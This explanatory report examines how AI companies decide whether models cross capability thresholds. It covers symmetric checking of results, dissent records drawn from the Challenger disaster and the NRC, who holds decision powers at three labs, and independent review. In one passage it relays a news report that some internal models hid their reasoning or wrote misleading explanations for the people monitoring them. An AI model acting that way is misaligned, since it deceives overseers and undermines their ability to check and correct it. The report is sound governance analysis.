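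This kind of procedure can be fair. Doctors use cheap screening tests in the same way, and send only the people who test positive for a more accurate test. This works when the first test rarely misses the disease. Anthropic's measure could miss AI-driven acceleration if something else, such as a shortage of chips, was slowing progress. A company that uses such a test should know how often it misses, or recheck some of the reassuring results too.

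Honest evaluators may also have good reason to doubt a surprising result. Suppose a test is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, and only 5% of models like this one are over the threshold. A worrying result will be a false alarm about 68% of the time, while a reassuring one will be wrong less than 1% of the time, so it makes sense to recheck only the worrying one. But if half of such models are over the threshold, either result will be wrong 10% of the time, and both deserve the same scrutiny. A company that says it is in a gray zone therefore can't easily use its expectations to justify rechecking only worrying results.

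The test of symmetry applies to how strictly a company checks its evidence, not to what it does afterwards. If missing a real threshold crossing would be much worse than a false alarm, the company should apply safeguards on weaker evidence than it would need to remove them. It can state this rule openly in its policy and still check reassuring and alarming results with equal care.

Anthropic could have passed the test by contacting all 16 participants, which would have meant only eleven more conversations. In a larger survey, a company could contact a random sample of the people who gave each answer. The interviewer should not know how each person originally answered, and the company should decide beforehand how to count people who don't respond. Outsiders and board members can ask for a list of every result that evaluators rechecked, including whether each result was worrying or reassuring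 and why the evaluators doubted it.

The test can mislead when companies differ in how much they disclose. Critics could fault Anthropic's follow-up only because they knew about it from the company's system card. A company that repeated tests with worrying results and didn't report doing so would look better. Outsiders should therefore not treat a lack of reported rechecks as a good sign. A company can also game the test by making token checks of its reassuring results, or by choosing evaluations too weak to produce any result worth rechecking.

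### Whether assuming the worst makes thresholds meaningless

If a company treated every inconclusive result as a crossing, almost every capable model might count as over every threshold. The thresholds would no longer distinguish the models that need more protection, and governments would learn to ignore announcements that a model had crossed one. Anthropic made a similar point about its threshold for novel biological weapons, which it later rewrote. On a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help" just by making them more productive. The company did not think this was the danger its policy was meant to address.

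Treating an inconclusive result as if the model had crossed the threshold can also make evaluators less honest. If the next safeguards don't exist yet, doing so would amount to a halt. Karnofsky thought this kind of consequence put pressure on Anthropic's staff to declare models below the threshold.

A company that bears the burden of proof can still find that a model falls below the threshold. Anthropic took on that burden in 2025 and still cleared Sonnet 4. In February 2026, it kept Claude Haiku 4.5, a major commercial model, under the weaker safeguards. A company can also wait to take on the burden until there is some positive sign, such as a model passing an early-warning test, so that a simple chatbot that fails basic biology questions does not need a trial with 580 people.

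The company has to show that the danger is below a stated limit, not that there is no danger at all. A large enough study can show this if the danger really is well below the limit. Collman and colleagues ask for such a limit when they write that leaving a risk out of a framework would be justified by a well-supported claim that it is "below X%". Their demand to cover unknown dangers as well is much harder to meet, because no trial can measure a danger that nobody has thought of.

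A company can also report "unresolved" as a separate result. Anthropic already does something like this in its tests on long virology tasks. A score below 50% helps rule out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% counts towards it, and anything in between calls for more evaluation. The policy could attach consequences to the middle range, such as limiting access to the model for 90 days while the company runs a named study, and keeping the limits if the study fails to rule out the danger. The company would then report a threshold as "crossed" only when it had evidence of a crossing, so the word would still be useful as a warning.

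This solution works less well if better models arrive before the study ends, as they did during the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, or if even temporary safeguards would be ruinous. The company then has to decide who should bear the risk while the answer is unknown. It may have good reasons to choose either itself or the public, but it should announce the choice before testing the model. Anthropic instead shifted the burden of proof after a hard case, less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6.

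## Records of internal dissent

When test results are inconclusive, competent people can disagree about what they mean, and some of a company's staff probably will. The published report usually gives only the view that prevailed. A dissent record also preserves the objections and the company's replies.

Suppose a team finds in a trial that a model gives novices little help with a laboratory task, but a biologist on the team objects that the novices had no time to learn to use the model well. The team can answer the objection by repeating the trial after a day of training and getting about the same result. If a manager instead replies that there is no time before the launch, the objection has only been overruled, though the final report could read almost the same as if it had been answered.

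The date of an objection matters too, because an honest team can miss a flaw that nobody has noticed but needs a good reason to ignore one that a colleague pointed out before the decision. Anthropic's follow-up with the five worried respondents to its Claude Opus 4.6 survey would have been easier to judge if outsiders could read each person's original reasons next to their later answer.

### The Challenger launch decision

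On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed how that advice was handled.

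The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of soot had leaked past the seals on that flight. On a conference call with NASA, the engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold made the rubber stiff and slow to seal. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended against launching below 53°F.

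NASA's managers disliked this advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. Another manager said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague made their case again with sketches and photographs, but by Boisjoly's account, a senior manager asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

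The managers had reversed the burden of proof. Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved the seals would fail, because five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

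The disagreement never reached NASA's top officials. When Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Later that night, Mulloy phoned the head of the shuttle programme about the weather at sea but did not mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had resolved the issue. At five the next morning, the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters heard that there had been a concern and that everyone now agreed. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched had they known all the facts. Hindsight makes that conclusion easier to believe, but the officials should at least have had the chance to decide.

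A record of everyone's final position on the Challenger launch would have shown unanimous support, but not that managers had reversed the engineers' advice in about half an hour without any new tests. A full record would have included that reversal and the managers' reasons for it. One manager testified that in earlier tests, O-rings had still sealed after testers cut large pieces out of them. This partly answered the worry about damage to the seals, but not Boisjoly's worry that a stiff seal might move too late.

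### How a risk can come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that nobody had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. For years, engineers and managers had found unexpected damage to the seals, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Each judgment made similar damage seem normal on the next flight, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* applies her conclusions to the conference call.

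Much of the official record fits her account. According to the Rogers Commission, managers at NASA and Thiokol at first did not see that the joint was faulty, then did not fix it, and finally accepted the danger as part of flying. In July 1985, NASA formally constrained launches because of seal damage, but Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly had accepted some of the risk. His main chart that evening gave the reasons to keep flying in ordinary conditions.

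If Vaughan was right, board members would have needed the objections from years earlier as well as those from the last night, to see whether people had stopped objecting because someone had fixed the problem or because nothing had gone wrong yet. Staff at an AI company could also stop objecting because nothing had gone wrong. A test score that alarmed them in 2025 might seem ordinary by 2026.

Vaughan's account also shows why an overruled objection is poor evidence of strategic misreporting. The managers could have sincerely believed that the seals would hold. But good faith also requires a process in which they would have accepted an unwelcome answer, and they were unlikely to accept one while demanding proof that the seals would fail.

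### A formal procedure for disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has an unusually detailed procedure for disagreement among its staff. Employees can file a "non-concurrence" to object to a draft before the agency adopts it, or a "differing professional opinion" to challenge a position it has already adopted. The NRC (2023) described the procedure in a directive that it has since revised.

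The employee normally talks to managers first. If that fails, they fill in a form that describes the agency's position, their own view, and what they expect to happen if the agency keeps its position. An official screens the form and may try to broker an agreement. Without an agreement, the agency appoints a panel, usually of three people, and the employee can nominate candidates for one place. The chair can't be the employee's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel also excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.

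The panel and the employee then agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker objection than the one the employee raised. The panel aims to investigate and report within 75 working days. A senior manager, who can reject the panel's advice, then has 30 working days to issue a written decision with reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners who run the agency.

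The agency keeps the case file for 30 years. Employees can ask it to publish the file without their names, though managers have the final say. If staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a differing opinion, they must attach the case file. Under a similar rule at NASA, the people who approved the launch would have received the engineers' objection.

The NRC's procedure for resolving differing professional opinions is slow. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, described a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for only 10 days with one generator, so the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC approved both requests, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. The 2023 directive sets a target of 135 working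 days, or about 27 weeks, for resolving such a case. That is roughly three times the 62 days in dispute, so the reactor could have finished running on one generator long before anyone ruled on the objection. An AI company that releases a new model every few months would need a much faster procedure, and would need to use it before each release.

In March 2026, the NRC introduced changes meant to greatly reduce the time spent on each differing view, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). An official told Nuclear News that the agency had been "pretty slow" and that many of the issues were not very significant for safety. Congress and the White House had also been pressing the agency to become more efficient, so it would be worth checking whether staff now get answers sooner or whether the answers are only shorter.

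### Whether staff trust the procedure

An internal study of reprisals, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that 77% of employees in a 2015 survey thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, up from 45% in 1998. About 62% were willing to use one of the two formal procedures, but about 15% were not, and 82% of those unwilling employees were worried about negative consequences. Roughly one employee in eight was therefore both unwilling to use the procedures and worried about the consequences, not counting the many who were unsure.

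About a third of employees thought using the procedures harmed careers, and about half didn't know. The concern had some basis. In 2010, the agency's inspector general found several cases in which employees received lower performance ratings soon after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the reason. In 2014, Senator Edward Markey told a congressional hearing that a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had contacted his staff (*Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, Government Executive, 2014).

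The NRC study concluded that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment", in which fear of speaking up affects whole groups of staff. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same study. The survey can't establish whether managers were punishing people. Employees who expect punishment will keep quiet even if they are wrong about it, so fear of reprisal matters almost as much as actual reprisal to anyone reading a dissent record.

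### What AI companies provide

Anthropic's policy requires the company to ask staff for comprehensive feedback on each risk report, particularly on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the draft. After they approve the report, they must send the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also commits to sharing the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so many people could notice if the public version left out something important.

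This would have helped with one of the failures in the Challenger case, because objections reach people above the managers who overruled them. But the board and the trust usually receive them after the decision. The policy also does not require a written reply to each objection, or a record of whether the person who raised it was satisfied. It makes sense for the company to use the feedback to improve the report. But if it keeps only the improved version, readers can't tell which problems the staff had to point out.

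Anthropic has a separate channel for employees who think the company has broken its policy. They can report anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must investigate, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It promises to protect employees who report from retaliation. It also promises that non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticising the company, will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that they signed one.

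These protections work best for reports of misconduct. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 60%, while the Responsible Scaling Officer puts it at 20%. If the officer followed every step of the policy, the researcher has no breach to report. The disagreement belongs in the internal feedback, where the rules for recording and answering it are much looser.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets employees report possible violations, or concerns about how the company is applying the framework, under a general policy for raising concerns. OpenAI also commits to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This gives employees something specific to object to, but doesn't commit OpenAI to recording their objections. In 2024, after public criticism,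 OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements that it had tied to their shares. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations, but a scientist who thinks colleagues have misread a biology test isn't reporting a violation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, adds some protection. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the act relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, while giving public bodies ways to check. Developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers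 must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists. Someone who only thinks a reassuring test was too weak to support its conclusion might not qualify, even though this kind of objection would most help an outsider assess a threshold determination.

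### The employee concerns of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

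Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Researchers and other staff also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

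The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but weak evidence that either made a threshold determination in bad faith. The sources were mainly worried about what executives might do with unreleased models. Mills did not report how many employees held each view or link their doubts to a particular determination. Neither company's reply disputed that staff were worried. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that same month, so its leaders may have shared some of the concern.

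A board member could learn much more by comparing the article with the company's records. If staff had already raised the same concerns internally, the board could check who had read them and how they replied. If the internal feedback contained nothing similar, staff might not trust the official channels. The NRC study warned that employees who are afraid to raise concerns internally may take them to Congress, campaign groups or the media instead. Some may also go to the press after losing a fair hearing, so the board would need to ask before drawing a conclusion.

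### How to read a dissent record

A lack of objections to a close call is a warning sign. Suppose 12 people assess a model, and the evidence is so balanced that each has a 25% chance of disagreeing with the majority. If they judge independently, the chance that all 12 agree is about 3% (0.75¹²). If only one in five of those who disagree would put it in writing, each person has a 5% chance of recording a dissent, and the chance of an empty record rises to about 54% (0.95¹²). An empty record is therefore much more likely to mean that people kept quiet than that they all agreed.

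Unanimity is less suspicious when colleagues have read the same data and discussed it together, because their judgments aren't independent. It is not suspicious at all when a model is plainly below the threshold. The company can make unanimity more informative by asking each assessor to write down a probability and the best argument against their own view before the group meets. This also preserves objections that people later drop. At the NRC, informal discussions don't require written records, so if a manager talks someone out of an objection early on, there may be no record of it.

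Dissent alone is weak evidence of bias. In a company with hundreds of researchers, somebody will object to most important decisions, and some of the objections will be wrong. Suppose somebody objects to 60% of sound determinations and 75% of biased ones. An outsider who began with a 50% suspicion of bias should raise it only to about 56% on learning of an objection. But if the company leaves a specific, serious objection unanswered in 10% of sound determinations and 40% of biased ones, finding one should raise the suspicion from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented, but they show why the company's replies matter more than the number of objections.

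Changes in the number of objections from year to year are also hard to interpret. When the NRC reviewed its dissent procedures in 2018, Harrison (2018) concluded in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that the number of formal dissents could rise or fall for good or bad reasons. More objections might mean that decisions had become worse or that people felt safer speaking up. A company that wanted to look open could also record many minor objections, or appoint someone to argue against every release, while settling serious disagreements in unrecorded conversations. Board members can check for this by privately asking a few assessors for their strongest objection and then looking for it in the record.

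Publishing the records could make staff more guarded. Few people use the NRC's procedures, so the agency removed some survey figures from the public version of its reprisal study to protect their anonymity. Specialists at an AI company would be just as easy to identify. They also know that lawyers might quote their words in court, and many own shares that could lose value if a worrying memo became public. They might write blandly or not write at all.

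Some evidence suggests that openness can help. Harrison cites a review of other organisations' practices, which reported that staff survey results at the US Food and Drug Administration improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible. But those opinions may have been visible mostly within the agency. An AI company could keep the full record for its board and an independent reviewer, and publish a summary of each serious objection and the reply, without names. Objectors should be able to read the summary before publication and add a sentence if it misrepresents them.

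## Who decides and who can overrule

An objection to a threshold determination can change the outcome only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Decision rights are the formal powers to make, block or reverse a determination. To judge how far to trust a company's conclusion, outsiders need to know who holds these rights and what those people stand to gain from a release.

### Four powers over a determination

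Suppose a company tests whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task. Its evaluators produce the evidence, and they choose how many people take part and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Someone then interprets the results, for instance by judging whether a 10-point improvement counts as significant help. Someone in authority approves the official conclusion that the model is below the threshold. Someone may also have the power to block the release or reverse that conclusion.

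A person who wants the release can use any of these powers to get it. They could, even in good faith, run a trial too small to detect a danger, compare the results with a convenient baseline, ask for more research after every worrying result, or never use their power to block.

Separating the powers gives more people a chance to notice a serious flaw in a determination. Suppose each person who handles the determination has a 30% chance of missing the flaw. One person holding all four powers would miss it 30% of the time, while four people who each hold one power and judge independently would all miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). Four executives who all own shares in the company do not judge independently, so separating the powers among them would help much less.

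Concentrated power also makes a reassuring announcement less informative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and an executive who gains from releases would announce "not crossed" for 95% of models below the threshold and 60% of those above it. The announcement should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 21%. A reviewer with nothing to gain might make the same announcement for 90% of models below the threshold and only 20% of those above it, which should lower the estimate to about 9%. The outsider can't tell whether the executive was honest about this particular model.

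The power to block a decision is of little use without information about its risks. NASA's top officials could have stopped the Challenger launch, but nobody told them that the engineers had objected.

### Who holds the powers at three companies

The table shows how the companies' published frameworks divide the four powers.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | In-house experts, who also draft the risk report | Staff who test each model and compile a report on its capabilities | Staff who run the evaluations, with outside experts "as needed" |
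| Interpreting it | In-house experts, and the Responsible Scaling Officer on what the policy means | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Approving the determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the group | Not named |
| Blocking or reversing it | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report in one special case | Board may reverse any decision | Not named |

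Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer an unusually wide role. Under its policy, the officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, and approves decisions to develop or release models. In the automated-research determination on Claude Mythos Preview, the same person supplied the main evidence, interpreted it, and made the final decision with the chief executive.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the risk report after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. Anthropic set up the Trust to have no financial stake in the company and gave it a say in who sits on the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk competitors already pose. The board must also approve any change to the policy, after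 consulting the Trust, so the officer and the chief executive can't rewrite a threshold by themselves.

OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement.

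The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for every model that OpenAI's framework covers, which is a strength, but its independence is limited. Under the framework, the company's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can reject the group's advice or act without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership could also decline to reappoint a member who often objected to releases.

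OpenAI's framework gives its board more formal power than Anthropic's policy gives its board in ordinary cases. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the framework doesn't require the board to review a determination before a release. Using this power can also be difficult. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. That dispute wasn't about a capability threshold, but directors would surely remember it when considering whether to overrule the chief executive on one.

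Accounts also differ on who produces OpenAI's evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated this report without first asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed and that the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to the company's head of safety. Neither side disputes that different senior staff are now responsible for different risks. These staff may know their subjects better than a general team would, but fewer people may see all the evidence about a model before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group.

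Google discloses the least about who makes these decisions. Its framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before Google releases a model that has reached a dangerous level, but it doesn't identify that function or explain who can overrule it. The one-paragraph governance section commits to clearly defined responsibilities but lists none. Google may have excellent internal procedures, but outsiders can't give it credit for them or tell whether the people who accept the risk are also responsible for the product's sales.

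### Checks that depend on the answer

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report meets two conditions. The first is that it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is past its automated-research threshold. The second is that the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the second condition applies, but the first depends on the company's own determination.

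So if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, its policy doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. Outside review is required only after the company decides that the model has reached the threshold, which is the conclusion it has most reason to avoid. The rule on board approval has a similar gap. If Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low, it doesn't need an argument about marginal risk, and the chief executive and the officer can approve the report without the board. Google's framework automatically counts a model that has reached none of the listed levels as an acceptable risk, but doesn't specify who confirms that it has reached none.

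Such rules can produce a biased record even at an unbiased company. Suppose a company makes 40 close determinations, 20 of "crossed" and 20 of "not crossed", and gets four of each wrong. Outside reviewers see only the "crossed" determinations and correct half of the errors in them. That leaves two false alarms and four missed crossings, so errors in favour of release outnumber errors against it by two to one, even though the company's original errors were evenly split.

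Anthropic's first condition became harder to interpret in November 2026, when the company announced that it had met the automated-research threshold but that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. The policy applies the term "highly capable" to models, but one of the two ways to meet the threshold depends on the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic could argue that no single model has crossed the threshold and that its next risk report, due by February 2027, therefore needs no outside review. Treating its most advanced models as highly capable from now on would better fit the rule's purpose. Choosing the narrower interpretation without a good explanation would look like soft defection.

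The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review, a power it has had since April 2026. It had not requested one for the August risk report, according to Mowshowitz, who thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. Anthropic therefore accepted more scrutiny than its policy required, which is some evidence of good faith, but because the review was voluntary, Anthropic could decline the next one.

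### The terms of outside review

METR's review of the February 2026 risk report was a pilot, and its terms favoured Anthropic. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review, though it did neither. METR could have disclosed any removal. Anthropic also let METR tell the public throughout that a review was in progress, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had used its veto and the promised review had never appeared.

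The threat of a veto could still have made the reviewers more cautious, although it did not stop METR from severely criticising the evidence. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so the pilot did not test whether the company would allow a review that rejected its main conclusion. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not suppress a review.

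The reviews Anthropic's policy requires would have better terms. Reviewers would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how Anthropic had treated them. They would see the full report except for what Anthropic had to withhold for legal reasons. They would assess the report's reasoning and whether the public version left out anything important to their disagreements.

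Anthropic also restricts who can do this work. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved can have a financial interest in the company, and those people can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. The organisation's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but since April 2026 it has needed the Trust's approval. This resembles the arrangement for financial audits under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor.

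METR used different rules for a joint study of several companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participants saw a draft a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval to publish it. However, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A right to withdraw can bias the published results, because companies that expect bad findings have the most reason to leave.

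Timing limits what any of these reviews can achieve. Anthropic made its determination about Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. METR received the supporting material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and published its review on 8 May, 87 days after the determination. By then, Anthropic had assessed the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The policy asks the reviewer to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but the reviewer may receive it up to a week after the board does, and the board normally gets it only after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

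### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence that an auditor's independence matters comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

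The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff also repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

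Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false reports put a plant's pollution just below the limit, so that the plant would satisfy the regulator without looking implausibly clean. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups also reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

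The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. The plants apparently had more reason to clean up once they could no longer count on a favourable report.

### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment shows that auditors can become much more honest when the companies they audit stop choosing and paying them. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the plants, but the experiment also used repeat measurements, which made false reports more likely to be caught. The 80% improvement came from all these changes together, so a company that only paid its reviewers through a separate fund shouldn't expect the same result.

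Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for AI than for chimney emissions. A second team can test the same chimney a few days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. No instrument can measure a threshold such as "significantly help", and the company sets the limit itself. Outsiders could still rerun a sample of automated tests, have different specialists grade the same laboratory protocols, or contact a random sample of the staff who answered a survey.

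The Gujarat auditors also seem to have misreported deliberately, since honest mistakes would not land just below the limit so often. Motivated reasoning is probably a more common danger at AI companies than deliberate misreporting. Independent review should help with that too, because reviewers with no preferred answer are in a similar position to the bargainers who read the testimony before learning which side they were on.

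Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, which the AI field does not yet have. METR acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to compare automated AI research with similar risks in biology or cybersecurity, and it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. If only two or three organisations can review a particular risk, choosing one at random makes little difference. Reviewers may also depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which they need to do their job. That gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies even if they never accept a fee.

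Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise polluters, which helps explain why honest reports led to cleaner plants. A critical review of an AI company might only embarrass it. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect independent reviewers to report more honestly, but much less reason to expect companies to make safer decisions as a result.

### Whether insiders or outsiders should decide

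One argument for leaving the decision to insiders is that they know more than outsiders. They have watched the model throughout training, know which tests went wrong, and can ask the person who ran them. METR, an outside organisation, read only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with survey participants. Insiders can also act within hours if someone finds a dangerous ability, and they don't need to send details of biological weapons tests or trade secrets to another organisation. If outsiders made the decision, executives might feel less responsible for the consequences.

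Outsiders also have biases. An organisation whose funding depends on public concern about AI may find it easier to report danger than safety. METR worked on the original idea of responsible scaling policies, so it may want them to succeed. And when several groups share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked the evidence properly.

These are good arguments for having insiders produce most of the evidence and act quickly in an emergency, but much weaker ones for letting the same people make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. A company can give a few outside reviewers access to confidential material under strict rules, as Anthropic did with METR. Speed matters most when the company needs to restrict a model, and nobody proposes requiring outside approval for that. A planned release can usually wait a few weeks for a second opinion, although the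 company may lose sales or fall behind a competitor.

METR also showed that outsiders can find mistakes despite knowing less. It noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", an error the company's own procedures had missed. Anthropic accepts much of the argument for outside judgment. It suggests in its policy that the best long-term arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which AI developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. But it argues that no well-established organisations yet do this kind of review. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, and that until then the company would be "grading its own homework".

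### The smallest useful change

Anthropic could make its determinations more credible by dropping the requirement in its policy that a model be "highly capable". Every risk report with important information missing from the public version would then need an outside review, whatever the company had concluded. Under the existing procedure, the Trust would approve the reviewer, the reviewer would see nearly everything, and Anthropic could not veto the result. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still make the decision, but they would know while drafting the report that someone without a stake in the release would examine it and publish an opinion.

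The change should be practical, since Anthropic has already allowed METR to review parts of two risk reports. Biological risks would need a different reviewer, but the policy lets the company divide a report among several reviewers. The main weakness is that a review could still arrive after a release. Anthropic could fix this by requiring the reviewer's opinion on the threshold determination before releasing a more capable model, though that would be a larger commitment and could delay some launches.

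Giving reviewers the power to block a release would be a larger change still, and it might give staff a reason to withhold their doubts, recreating the pressure that Karnofsky described under the old policy. Published disagreement is also enough for outsiders to judge whether a determination was reasonable. Governments may eventually want someone to be able to veto the most dangerous models, but they would then need powers to obtain evidence that companies preferred not to share.

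OpenAI could make a similar change. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group "may" seek an independent expert opinion on the evidence. Changing this to "must" for any close determination would give the group a view that did not come from colleagues. The board's safety committee should choose the expert, because the chief executive already appoints the group. Google would first have to name the people who decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level and those who can overrule them.

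## Decisions that cost the company something

Independent reviewers make it harder for a company to give a convenient answer. A company can also show good faith by giving an answer that harms its interests enough that a biased company would have avoided it.

### When a cost is informative

Economists call this costly signalling. A five-year warranty is one example. A manufacturer of reliable washing machines can offer one cheaply, while a manufacturer of bad ones would lose more on repairs than it gained in sales. Buyers can therefore infer reliability from the warranty but not from an advertisement, since both manufacturers can afford to advertise.

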